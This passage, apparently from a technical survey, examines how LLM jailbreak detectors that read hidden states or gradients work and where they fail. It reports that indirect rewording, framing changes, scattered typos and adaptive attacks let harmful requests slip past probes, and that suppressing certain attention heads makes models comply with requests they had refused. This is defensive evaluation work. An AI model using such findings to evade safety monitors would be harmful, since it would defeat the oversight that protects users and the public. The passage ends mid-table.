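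One flat boundary may not be enough if there are several kinds of harm. Suppose harmless requests have hidden states (0, 0) and (3, 3), and harmful ones have (4, 0) and (0, 4). No straight line separates the two groups, but two limits do: the first entry must be at most 3.5, and so must the second. SaP, short for Safety Polytope, learns a set of such limits. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, first pass the hidden state h through a small trainable layer g. They then define the safe region as every h for which

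φ_k · g(h) ≤ ξ_k for all k = 1 … K.

Each direction φ_k and its limit ξ_k define one flat side of the region. SaP classifies a text as unsafe if it breaks at least one limit. During training, a safe example incurs a penalty for every limit it breaks or nearly breaks, and an unsafe example incurs a penalty unless it breaks its assigned limit by a clear margin. The language model itself does not change.

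Chen and colleagues found that some limits specialized, although the training labels were only "safe" or "unsafe". One responded mainly to kidnapping and another to bullying. On a large collection of labelled questions and answers, accuracy with Ministral-8B rose from 76.8% with one limit to 82.5% with forty. But many limits stayed inactive. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, a 2026 follow-up, describes a training method that encourages more even use of them.

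As a detector, SaP was less accurate on the attack data than an ordinary neural network of the same size. SaP scored 91.2% and the network 97.3% with Llama-2 7B, and 90.8% and 92.9% with Ministral-8B. SaP's best-known result, a fall in attack success on Llama-2 from 12.9% to 0.3%, comes instead from pushing the model's hidden states back inside the safe region while the model writes. When Chen and colleagues used the region to reject requests, Ministral's score on a general-knowledge exam fell from 63.4% to 28.5%. If a rejected question counted as wrong, the detector must have rejected at least a third of the exam's harmless questions.

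The four detectors need quite different amounts of labelled data:

| Detector | Flags a prompt when | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Its hidden states favour refusal words over a range of layers | Harmful prompts to collect the words; 6 safe and 6 unsafe prompts to choose the layers |
| JBShield | Both concept scores are high | About 30 harmless, 30 harmful and 30 jailbreak prompts |
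| HSF | A classifier's score is above 0.5 | 6,000 harmful and 6,000 harmless queries, plus jailbreak templates for Mistral |
| SaP | It breaks at least one learned limit | Texts labelled safe or unsafe; for the attack tests, 80% of the prompts from the three strongest attacks |

Jiang and colleagues describe HiddenDetect as training-free. It fits no weights, but it needs labelled examples to choose its words and layers, and two of its six unsafe prompts are text jailbreaks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues classify all four detectors as needing jailbreak data, although HSF used none for Llama-2.

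### Choosing the layer and the token

Early layers have done little to combine words into a meaning, while late layers are closer to choosing the next word. This is one reason to use the middle layers, as Kramár and colleagues do. Consistent with this, Jiang and colleagues found that the gap in refusal signal between unsafe and safe prompts grew through the middle layers and shrank towards the end. The signal also peaked later for jailbreaks than for direct requests, so a layer that works well for direct requests may be too early for jailbreaks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that the most informative layers differ between models, and even between prompts to the same model.

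A detector can reduce its dependence on one layer by averaging over several. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) stores the hidden states of about 20,000 malicious and 45,000 harmless training examples. At each layer in a chosen range, it finds the stored examples nearest to the new prompt and computes the share that are malicious, then averages these shares across the range. Azov and colleagues define the range by relative depth, such as from a quarter to three quarters of the way up, so that they can reuse it on models with different numbers of layers. Other settings, especially the threshold, may still need adjusting for each model.

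HiddenDetect, JBShield and SALLIE all use the last token's hidden state, which can draw on the whole prompt. The last token has another advantage in chat models, because chat software wraps every prompt in a fixed template that ends with the same few tokens (four in Qian and colleagues' tests). Any difference in the last token's hidden state must therefore come from the text before it. In Azov and colleagues' tests, the last token gave a higher F1 score than the average over all tokens in three of four combinations of model and input type.

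The last token's hidden state is less suitable when only a small part of a long text is harmful, because it has to summarize the whole text. It also cannot show where the harmful part is. A detector can instead score every token and combine the scores.

### Combining scores from many tokens

Let s_j be the probe's score for token j in a text of n tokens. Kramár and colleagues compare several ways of turning these scores into a single score S for the text, a step known as *pooling*:

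- Mean: S = (1/n) Σ s_j.
- Moving average: E_j = α s_j + (1 − α) E_{j−1}, starting from E_0 = 0, and S is the largest E_j. They use α = 0.5.
- Attention: S = Σ a_j s_j / Σ a_j, where a_j = exp(q·h_j) and q is a second learned vector.
- Maximum: S is the largest s_j.

The attention rule is a weighted mean in which the probe learns how much weight to give each token. Kramár and colleagues' version first passes the hidden states through a small neural network, then adds several such weighted means. A server can apply any of these rules while the text is still arriving. For attention, it needs only two running totals, the weighted sum and the sum of the weights.

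Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, of which 999 score −1 and one in the middle scores 8. The mean is (8 − 999)/1000 = −0.99, close to the −1 it would be without the high score. The maximum is 8. The moving average reaches 0.5×8 + 0.5×(−1) = 3.5 and then falls back toward −1. With attention, the text's score depends on the learned weights. If the high-scoring token gets 1,000 times the weight of every other token, the text's score is also about 3.5.

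Kramár and colleagues also tried a compromise that takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens. (Their version weights the tokens within each window, but the plain average shows the idea.) It barely reacts to a single high score but reacts fully to a run of ten:

| Pooling rule | One token scores 8 | Ten tokens in a row score 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.99 | −0.91 |
| Best ten-token average | −0.10 | 8.00 |
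| Moving average | 3.50 | 7.99 |
| Attention, with 1,000 times the weight | 3.50 | 7.19 |
| Maximum | 8.00 | 8.00 |

The maximum has the opposite weakness to the mean, because every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose each harmless token independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold. A harmless text of 1,000 tokens then triggers a false alarm about 1% of the time. For a text of 100,000 tokens, the chance is

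1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 0.63.

To keep the false alarm rate at 1% for the longer text, the rate per token would have to be about 1 in 10 million. Neighbouring hidden states share much of their content, so tokens are not independent. False alarms therefore tend to cluster in the same texts, and the true rate would probably be lower than 63%. Even so, if the detector uses the maximum token score, a threshold set on short texts may be far too low for long ones.

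Length is also a problem for attention pooling. If the text in the example grows to 100,000 tokens and the weights stay the same, the single high score counts for only about 1% of the total and S falls to −0.9. Kramár and colleagues also found that attention probes raised too many false alarms on long inputs. Their alternative, MultiMax, learns several scores per token, takes the maximum of each over the whole text and adds the maxima.

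### What remains during a successful jailbreak

All these detectors work only if the hidden states differ between harmful and harmless requests even when the model complies with both. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, tested for this difference by examining the model's *attention heads*, the parallel parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Llama-3-8B has 32 in each layer.

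Yin and colleagues started with about 10,000 attack prompts and kept only those where the model refused the original request but complied with the attack version. That left 378 pairs for Llama-2 7B and 176 for Llama-3 8B. They computed a *refusal direction* at a middle layer by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. They then worked backwards from that layer to estimate how much each earlier attention head contributed to the refusal direction on harmless, harmful and attack prompts.

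Three groups of attention heads responded differently to harmful and harmless requests. In Llama-3, 80 heads behaved much the same whether or not the request was part of an attack. Another 21, mostly in the first four layers, contributed less under attack, and 17, mostly in the middle layers, contributed more. The corresponding counts in Llama-2 were 43, 20 and 19. The exact counts mean little because they depend on the cut-off for how much two distributions can overlap and still be classed as different. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.4 shrinks Llama-3's last two groups to 7 and 8 heads, and raising it to 0.6 expands them to 45 and 51.

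Yin and colleagues then suppressed the 21 vulnerable heads in Llama-3, with no detector in place, and the model complied with 99.5% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. When they suppressed 21 random heads instead, it complied with only 4.0%. For Llama-2, the figures were 83.7% and 10.2%. This is strong evidence that the vulnerable heads help cause refusal in these models, although real jailbreaks may also work in other ways.

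The evidence on the heads that respond more strongly under attack is weaker. In Llama-2's middle layers, the average size of the refusal signal fell from 0.397 for plain harmful requests to 0.222 during successful attacks, so the signal persisted at little more than half its usual strength. Suppressing the strengthened heads reduced it by a further 18%, so most of the remaining signal is unexplained. In Llama-3, the signal fell from 0.0086 to 0.0062 under attack, and suppressing the heads reduced it by another 14%.

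Part of the persistent signal in the strengthened heads may also reflect the attack template rather than the harm. When Yin and colleagues divided each head's contribution among the tokens of the prompt, the words of the harmful request affected vulnerable and strengthened heads about equally. The two groups differed because the template around the request lowered the contributions of the vulnerable heads and raised those of the strengthened heads. Testing harmless requests in the same templates would help to settle the question, but the three sets of prompts in this experiment did not include any.

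Yin and colleagues also built a detector. It scores each head by measuring how far the head's output at the end of the prompt points in the refusal direction, then subtracting the head's average on harmless prompts and dividing by its standard deviation. It averages the m highest scores among the heads that separate harmful from harmless prompts well, and flags the prompt if this average is above a threshold. The detector is not limited to the strengthened heads, so its accuracy does not depend on whether the explanation of those heads is correct.

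They tested it on ten datasets, each with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. The measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. The comparison in the table treats the model's own refusals as if they were a detector:

| Model | Refusals, all ten datasets | Detector, all ten datasets | Refusals, HarmBench attacks | Detector, HarmBench attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
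| Gemma-2B | 0.470 | 0.853 | 0.737 | 0.916 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.514 | 0.816 | 0.771 | 0.931 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.519 | 0.798 | 0.766 | 0.925 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.664 | 0.752 | 0.832 | 0.797 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.797 | 0.888 | 0.864 | 0.891 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.506 | 0.860 | 0.565 | 0.901 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.470 | 0.847 | 0.666 | 0.929 |

The detector beat the model's refusals overall on all seven models. With Llama-3, it also outscored WildGuard, a dedicated text classifier, by 0.888 to 0.880. The overall averages weight each dataset by its size, and SALAD-Bench supplies about 39% of the prompts. Llama-2, one of the two models in the main study, had the lowest overall score, and its detector did worse than its refusals on the HarmBench attacks. Macro-F1 on balanced data also doesn't measure how many harmful prompts the detector would catch at a false-positive rate of 1% or less.

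### Three claims about the same signal

These experiments bear on three easily confused claims, each harder to establish than the one before: that the hidden states contain information about harm, that a particular probe finds it, and that an attacker cannot keep the probe from finding it.

The two-entry probe from earlier shows how a probe can miss a harmful request even when the hidden state still indicates harm. Its score was 2 times the first entry, minus the second entry, minus 1. Suppose the first entry alone indicates harm, and a jailbreak changes the hidden state from (3, 1) to (3, 6). The first entry stays the same, but the score drops from 4 to −1 and the probe misses the request. A probe that used only the first entry would have caught it.

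Yin and colleagues' measurements support the first claim, that the information is present, for the attacks and models they studied. This claim is fairly weak, since hidden states carry a great deal of information about the text, and some function of them will probably separate almost any two groups of prompts. Their suppression experiments support the stronger claim that the model uses part of this information when it refuses.

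Only tests of a particular probe can support the second claim, and only for the kinds of prompt tested. On Llama-2, HSF let through none of the successful DeepInception attacks when it used seven tokens but many when it used six or eight, although the model and its hidden states were the same each time.

Testing the third claim requires adaptive attacks. Yin and colleagues tested detection only against static attacks, so high scores in their tests are weak evidence that a detector would withstand someone who knows how it works and tries to avoid it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that attackers with full knowledge of HiddenDetect could bring its true positive rate close to zero and still obtain harmful answers.

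## Paraphrase and whether detectors read meaning or wording

A filter that looks for particular words misses a request that uses different ones. Detectors that use hidden states or gradients could avoid this problem, because a model has to work out what a request means in order to answer it. They catch paraphrases reliably only if the model represents the request as harmful, the detector responds to that representation rather than to something that usually accompanies it, and rewording leaves the representation largely unchanged. There is good evidence that models can recognize harm, but the other two conditions often fail.

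### Whether the model represents harm

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, asked three models directly whether prompts were safe. Llama-3.1-8B correctly classified 99.8% of the requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and every prompt from two collections of ordinary instructions. The lowest score for any model on any collection was 96.5%. The test was easy, though, because AdvBench's requests state their aims openly and most ordinary instructions are about unrelated subjects, so a model could get most answers right from vocabulary alone.

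Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, used harder material, 450 pairs that each match a harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in a similar form. For example, one request might ask for help deploying malware and the other for help analysing it during an authorized investigation. Probes trained on labelled pairs could tell the two kinds apart in all three models tested this way. The hidden states therefore contain information about harm beyond the topic, and a probe can find it when topic alone can't separate its training examples.

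### What a probe learns from ordinary examples

Most probes are trained on datasets in which the harmful and harmless prompts differ in many ways at once. Wang, Wei and colleagues trained such probes on the last token's hidden state at the final layer, and the probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. But naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short runs of words, scored between 84% and 100% on the same data, and usually over 95%. A high score on these datasets is therefore poor evidence that a probe responds to meaning, though the comparison doesn't prove that the probes rely on individual words.

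In the next, more direct experiment, Wang, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that responds to harm should let the harmless version pass. They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless versions to remove the sentence patterns of the harmful originals.

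For Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench, the probe's accuracy was 99.5% on the original data, 20.6% on the harmless substitutes and 96.0% on the paraphrased substitutes. Since all the substitutes are harmless, the errors on them are false alarms, and the probe wrongly flagged 79.4% of them before paraphrasing and 4.0% after. The experiment included no paraphrases of harmful requests, so it doesn't show how many of those the probe would catch. A probe that depends on sentence patterns might well miss harmful requests that avoid them.

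(One sentence in the paper treats low accuracy on the substitutes as the sign of a probe that does understand harm. The rest of the analysis makes sense only if "harmless" is the correct answer for them.)

The pattern held for three models and four collections of harmful requests. The probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of the substitutes. Logistic regression and a small neural network made about as many false alarms as the original type of classifier. Accuracy also fell on unfamiliar datasets, whichever layer the probe used. Individual words mattered too, as the probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process.

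The substitutes are somewhat artificial because GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that looked or sounded like the harmful words. Real users would rarely write such sentences, so the false alarm rates don't apply to ordinary traffic. Comparing the two harmless versions is still informative, since their content is meant to be the same.

Wang, Wei and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. Schwarz's results point more towards the training data as the cause. Probes trained on AdvBench and ordinary instructions caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the main set of 70 pairs, but they also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless partners (69 of the 70 with one version of Llama). Other kinds of classifier trained on the same hidden states raised fewer false alarms but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests. Text-only classifiers trained on the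 same broad data also got worse on the pairs, so hidden states are not the only cause. Probes trained on matched pairs did tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so better training examples can fix at least part of the problem.

### What happens when harmful requests are reworded

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured missed requests directly. It used 647 harmful requests, each written in three versions: an indirect one that implies the aim, a direct one that states it plainly, and a blunt one. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, gave harmful help in at least one of eight attempts for 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones, and 340 of the indirect ones.

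Karne tested three detectors that use Gemma's hidden states. One is a linear probe on the request's last token, and another is an attention probe over the whole prompt. The third, Latent Guard, compares a prompt's hidden state h with the average hidden states of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts:

s = cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average).

It averages this score over several layers. Karne also tested four text classifiers, and set every threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. Gemma refused 344 requests in their blunt version but answered them in a softer one. The last column of the table counts how many of these got past the detector in a version Gemma answered.

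| Detector | Uses | Indirect requests flagged | Direct requests flagged | Blunt requests flagged | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Hidden states | 43% | 79% | 94% | 270 |
| Attention probe | Hidden states | 45% | 94% | 99% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | Hidden states | 44% | 72% | 87% | 261 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 15% | 77% | 94% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 40% | 89% | 99% | 245 |
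| WildGuard | Text | 54% | 88% | 99% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 59% | 74% | 76% | 153 |

All seven detectors flagged fewer requests as the wording became less explicit. The three hidden-state detectors did no better than the text classifiers overall, and the two best text classifiers missed far fewer of the 344 requests. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the probes, which learned from only 3,000 prompts. AUROC was a poor indicator of missed requests. The linear probe flagged fewer than half of the indirect requests, despite an AUROC of 0.91 on them.

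The hidden-state detectors also missed most of the indirect requests that mattered most, those that Gemma answered. They caught only 21% to 24% of these, compared with 66% to 71% of those it refused. Raising the false positive rate to 10% still left between 93 and 170 of the 344 requests undetected.

To find out why, Karne measured how far each request's hidden states lay along the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. Scores are in standard deviations of ordinary prompts, only 1% of which score above 2.1. On average, the 344 requests scored 3.8 lower in the softer version that Gemma answered than in the blunt version. The indirect requests that Gemma answered averaged 1.2, well below the 2.1 threshold. The signal itself was weaker, which made a detector built on it less effective.

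This is strong evidence that rewording can change the representation a detector uses, even when the request stays the same. Other directions in the model's hidden states may still carry information about the harm. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a similar effect using a tool that breaks hidden states into separate features. In a Gemma model, features associated with harm responded less strongly to disguised wording, and features associated with refusal weakened even more.

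Karne's rewrites deliberately changed how openly a request stated its aim, so they are a harsher test than swapping synonyms. Evidence on milder paraphrases comes mainly from a related problem, detecting honesty. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a direction meant to detect honesty had an almost perfect AUROC on the original kind of question but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases, whether they changed individual words, sentence structure, or both through back-translation. Those models had been trained on deliberately wrong answers, so the result is a reason for caution about probes in general but can't be used to estimate an error rate for harmful requests.

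Training on different wordings can help, at least for a text classifier. Before further training, Qwen3Guard caught 24% of the held-out indirect requests that Gemma answered. After Karne trained it on harmful requests in all three versions, it caught 98% but also flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording, apparently because it had learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in the same three versions to the training data cut those false alarms to 1.1%, with recall still at 89%. Karne did not try this with probes.

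### Using the framing as the signal

A request's *framing* is the way it presents its goal, for example by placing it in a story. Framing can make a model comply with a goal it would otherwise refuse. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, try to detect the change of framing itself. Their detector, FrameShield, must first separate framing from goal.

They built GoalFrameBench, a set of 6,269 prompts in which many pairs share a goal but differ in framing, or the reverse. A small network turns each hidden state into two vectors, one for the goal and one for the framing. Training pulls the goal vectors of two prompts together if the prompts share a goal, and does the same for framing. It also discourages overlap between the two vectors and requires them to preserve enough information to reconstruct the hidden state.

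FrameShield then looks only at the framing vector. From about 1,200 harmless prompts, it learns which combinations of entries vary most, and rescales them so that each has the same spread. This gives a new vector z, ordered from the most to the least variable combination. It ignores the first r entries, which account for 80% of the variation among harmless prompts, and adds up the squares of the rest:

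s(x) = Σ z_i², summed over i > r.

If r were 2 and z were (3, −1, 0.5, 2), the score would be 0.5² + 2² = 4.25. A high score means the framing is unusual in ways that harmless framings rarely are. The threshold should give an FPR of about 5% if harmless framing vectors are roughly normally distributed.

On GoalFrameBench, the version of FrameShield that selects its layer with labelled prompts was more accurate than JBShield on all eight models. Its accuracy ranged from 0.74 to 0.94, compared with 0.59 to 0.75 for JBShield. The largest gap was on Qwen2.5-7B, where FrameShield's accuracy was 0.94 and JBShield's was 0.66. On Llama-3 8B, their accuracy was almost equal (0.76 and 0.75), but FrameShield had a lower F1 score (0.69 compared with 0.75). A simpler version of FrameShield that always uses the last layer was more accurate than JBShield on seven of the eight models.

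These results are better evidence that the detector works than that the framing theory is correct. GoalFrameBench puts harmless goals into the same sorts of scenario as harmful ones, for example by presenting advice on preventing piracy as material for a film script. A detector that measured only framing would struggle to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts with the same framing. But the framing vector also contains information about the goal. On Llama-3 8B, framing explained 22% of the vector's variation and the goal explained 18%, so FrameShield may work partly by detecting the goal.

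The detector's performance on new goals was also uneven. When Farzam and colleagues built the harmless reference set from some categories of goal and tested on others, accuracy with the selected layer fell from 0.94 to 0.65 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.81 to 0.59 on Vicuna-13B, but rose from 0.76 to 0.83 on Llama-3 8B.

### Missing evidence on gradient-based detectors

No published study seems to have measured how many plain paraphrases of harmful requests a gradient-based detector catches, with a check that the paraphrases kept their meaning. The closest evidence is a second comparison by Farzam and colleagues, on requests that the PAIR attack had reframed. Their reported accuracies were:

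| Model | GradSafe | JBShield | FrameShield, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 62% | 84% | 95% |
| Llama-3 8B | 37% | 77% | 96% |
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 91% | 97% |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 88% | 92% |

GradSafe did badly, but reframing may not be the only reason. GradSafe depends on the model's safety training, which is weaker in Vicuna and Mistral. The comparison has no figures for the same requests in their plain form, so it can't show how much of the poor result comes from reframing and how much from the model.

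The figures for different detectors may not be comparable either. GradSafe's accuracy and F1 scores are consistent with a test set of only harmful prompts, so its accuracy is probably its true positive rate. FrameShield's scores are not consistent with such a set. If its 92% on Mistral is also a true positive rate, then about half of its flags were false alarms, given its F1 score of 0.64.

Gradient-based detectors may share the weakness that Karne found. If softer wording makes the model more likely to comply, it may also make the gradient that GradSafe computes for the reply "Sure" look more like the gradient for a harmless request. Testing GradSafe on Karne's three versions of each request would show whether this happens.

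### Harmless paraphrases as a statistical test

Paraphrases can also help to control false alarms. Scores are *exchangeable* if every ordering of them is equally likely. Suppose an operator scores a harmless prompt and 19 harmless paraphrases of it. If the 20 scores are exchangeable and there are no ties, the original has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest. A rule that flags the original only when it scores highest therefore has an FPR of 5%, however good or bad the classifier is. With n paraphrases, the general form of such a test is

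p = (1 + number of paraphrases that score at least as high as the original) / (n + 1).

Flagging the original only when p is at most α keeps the false positive rate at or below α. Punjabi's *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* uses this idea to audit classifiers and set a separate threshold for each prompt.

The guarantee covers only false alarms on harmless prompts, so it sets no minimum for the share of harmful prompts the detector catches. It also depends on the original and its paraphrases being exchangeable, which they may not be if a paraphrasing program tends to write longer or more formal sentences than people do.

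Punjabi audited five text classifiers with 150 pseudo-malicious prompts. At their default thresholds, the classifiers flagged between 5% and 92% of the harmless paraphrases. New thresholds brought the false positive rate to between 11% and 23%, but detection on a set of harmful requests, previously 36–100%, fell to 42% for Llama Guard 4 and 10–14% for the other four classifiers. Those four detection rates are no higher than the false positive rates on the harmless prompts. The method needs only a classifier's scores, so it could also be applied to probes and gradient-based detectors, but Punjabi reports no results for either.

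### Checking that a paraphrase is a fair test

A similarity score is not enough to show that a paraphrase is still harmful, because a small change in wording can make a harmful request harmless. Each of Schwarz's pairs contains a harmful request and a harmless one that are similar in topic and form.

A better check is whether a full answer to the paraphrase would also satisfy the original request, and vice versa. Karne used two language models to check this and rewrote the versions that failed. Two people then examined 100 sets of three versions without knowing which was which. One judged that all three versions made the same request in 97% of the sets, and the other in 100%. Farzam and colleagues describe no comparable check on the rewritten prompts in GoalFrameBench, so the rewriting may have changed the goal of some of its "harmful" prompts.

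A paraphrase can keep the same goal and still fail to obtain useful help, so the harmfulness of the answers must be checked separately. Karne graded each answer against the original request instead of the softer wording. Two automated graders both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344 requests (86%). Human reviewers rated nearly all of a sample of 200 answers harmful. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) tested a text-based defence and found that most rewordings that passed the defence's first filter did not produce harmful help.

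Checking the answer works only when the model gives one. If the model refuses, an evaluator has to judge whether the request itself is harmful, and should report these cases separately. Otherwise a detector can get a high score by catching requests that the model would have refused anyway.

Detector tests also need more than one paraphrase per request. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, gave five models the same 370 harmful requests in five forms, including back-translations and translations into Chinese. They measured the models' answers, not detectors. No form was the most dangerous for every model, and the average rate of harmful answers changed little between forms. But for 5.4% to 13.0% of the requests, depending on the model, the original wording got a safe answer and at least one other form got a harmful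 one. Averages can hide such cases, so a detector test should report the worst-case TPR as well as the average.

Some changes in a model's answers between versions of a request could be due to chance. To check this, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording to two of the models five times, at the setting that minimizes randomness. None of the 370 requests went from a safe answer to a harmful one. A probe's score for a fixed text hardly varies between runs, so in a detector test this check matters mainly for the model's answers and the judge's labels.

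Evaluators should paraphrase harmless requests in the same way, because otherwise they can't tell whether a detector responds to harm or to the paraphrasing tool's style. Zhou and colleagues included 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and found that 6% to 18% of them were answered in the original wording but refused in at least one other form.

The choice of paraphrasing tool can also bias the sample. Karne started with 714 requests and dropped 67, including 29 that the language model refused to rewrite. Most of those 29 concerned biology, so the results are weaker evidence about biological misuse than about other harms. Zhou and colleagues used translation software for most of their rewording because it does not refuse harmful text.

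## Typing errors and character-level disguise

Unlike a paraphrase, a typing error keeps the intended words and their order. When David and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B "What is the capital of Crance?", the model replied that the user probably meant France and that the answer was Paris. But the hidden state at the end of the question was 44° away from its direction for the correct spelling, more than the roughly 35° that typically separates two different prompts in the same model.

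### From letters to hidden states

Most common words have their own token in a model's vocabulary, but misspelt words often don't. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "young" is one token, while "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". Other typos replace one token with another. Either way, the first layer receives different numbers, and the model has to recover the intended word from the context.

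Models understand misspelt words well but not perfectly. Tsuji and colleagues gave models dictionary definitions and asked for the word being defined, using only definitions that each model had answered correctly when they were spelt correctly. One stray character in an important word reduced accuracy to 86% for Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, 93% with 9 billion and 95% with 27 billion. When the researchers switched off the 0.5% of the smallest model's neurons that responded most to typos, its accuracy on misspelt definitions fell from 86% to 73%. Its accuracy on correctly spelt definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%, so these neurons do more than correct spelling.

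David and colleagues measured how far a typo moves a model's hidden states. In 100 ordinary prompts, they replaced a letter with an adjacent one on the keyboard, using only typos that kept the number of tokens the same. They compared the hidden states with and without the typo at four layers in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. At the changed token, the hidden state kept roughly the same length but rotated by 43° to 56° on average, with no consistent trend from early to late layers.

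The angle limits how much a linear probe's score can change. If a hidden state x of length R rotates by an angle θ to x′, the straight-line distance between the two (the *chord*) is

‖x′ − x‖ = 2R sin(θ/2).

A linear probe with weights w then changes its score by at most

‖w‖ · 2R sin(θ/2).

If w has length 1 and R is 10, a rotation of 50° can change the score by up to 8.5, and a rotation of 5° by up to 0.9. The change reaches these limits only if the hidden state moves exactly along w. A large rotation is therefore a reason to test a probe, but it doesn't show that the probe fails.

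The effect of a typo fades quickly. About ten tokens later, the change in Llama's hidden states was less than 15% of its size at the typo, and the decline was similar in the other two models. Each later token's hidden state depends on its own content and on many earlier tokens, so one altered token soon has little effect on it. After two typos, the change was about 1.6 to 2 times as large as after one.

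What matters for a single-token probe is how much of the change remains at the token it uses. David and colleagues measured this at the end of the message in Llama's layer 31:

| Change to the text | Tokens between the change and the end | Rotation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° |
| Neighbouring letter | 10 | 4.7° |
| Question mark becomes a full stop | 1 | 7.9° |
| Question mark becomes a slash | 1 | 26.4° |
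| A different prompt | – | 34.6° |

(The paper's discussion gives 43° to 56° as the rotation at the end of the message, but those measurements are for the changed token.)

### What a few typos do to a probe

David and colleagues trained a linear probe on layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B, using the last token of the user's message. Their data contained 168,440 messages from 29 datasets, and about a third of the messages were malicious. They added several ordinary typing errors at once to messages that the probe had not trained on: a wrong letter in the last word, another a few words earlier, a misplaced capital and changes to the final punctuation. Not every error was possible in every message, and the average was 3.3 character edits per message.

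At a false positive rate of 1%, the true positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while AUROC barely changed. The typical malicious message kept almost the same score, but the scores of one in twenty dropped by about 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of those messages must still have outscored most harmless ones, which is enough to keep AUROC high, but many no longer scored above the threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate.

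Resetting the threshold does not solve the problem. The 85.4% figure already uses a threshold that flags 1% of the misspelt harmless messages.

Most of the malicious messages were *prompt injections*, which try to override the instructions that an application has given the model. Only 920 of the roughly 54,600 malicious messages came from AdvBench and HarmBench, the two collections of plain harmful requests, so the loss could be quite different for such requests. David and colleagues cite a more direct test, in which Yu and colleagues made character-level changes to the harmful keywords in AdvBench requests. Probe accuracy fell from about 95% to about 80% across four open models.

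### Probes that use one token or many

A more complex classifier did not help. A small neural network that used the same last token lost 12.5 points, about the same as the linear probe. Probes that pool many tokens did much better against the bundle, where the edits are mostly near the end. But the ranking changed when David and colleagues spread the edits through the message by putting a wrong letter in every second word:

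| Probe | Loss in TPR with edits near the end | Loss in TPR with edits throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Last token, linear | 12.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Average of the last 16 tokens, linear | 0.9 points | 4.5 points |
| Average over all tokens, small neural network | 0.3 points | 16.8 points |
| Attention over all tokens | 0.5 points | 3.8 points |
| MultiMax over all tokens | 0.5 points | 3.9 points |

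All these losses are at a 1% false positive rate. Edits near the end of a message are close to the only token that the first probe uses, but they affect only a small minority of the tokens in an average over the whole message. When every second word contains a typo, nearly every token is on or close to one, and an equal average includes them all. Attention and MultiMax can still rely on the few tokens that give the clearest signal.

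The last-token probe lost less performance with edits throughout the message than with the bundle, even though the bundle makes far fewer edits. This may be because the bundle also changes the final punctuation, next to the token the probe uses, while the other test changes only letters.

Equal averaging can't fully explain the 16.8-point loss. The 16-token probe also weights its tokens equally, and about half the words in its range have typos, but it lost only 4.5 points. The two probes also had different training settings, and one is linear while the other passes each token through a small neural network. The small advantage of attention and MultiMax over the 16-token average is uncertain, because their losses varied by more than a point between the five test splits.

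Typos in every second word also affected the models' answers. An automated judge found the answers to the clean and misspelt versions equivalent in 50% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and whether the prompt was malicious. With the bundle, the range was 82% to 96%. Across both tests and all three models, typos changed whether the model refused in 27 of 294 malicious pairs, switching it to complying in 15 and to refusing in 12. David and colleagues did not measure how often a single message both drew harmful help from the model and got past a probe.

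### Reading after a fixed suffix

A typo's effect fades with distance, so a single-token probe can avoid much of it by using a later token. David and colleagues add about 30 tokens of neutral, fixed text after the user's message, and the probe scores the hidden state at the end of this suffix.

The suffix does not affect the answer. A server normally stores intermediate results for each token in a *key-value cache* so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. After the probe produces its score, the server deletes the suffix's entries from the cache and writes the answer from the end of the original message.

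David and colleagues compared this repair with training the original probe on misspelt text. Each training message received a random mix of one to four kinds of edit, and the test used the same bundle as before:

| Last-token probe, at 1% FPR | TPR on clean text | TPR with typos | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
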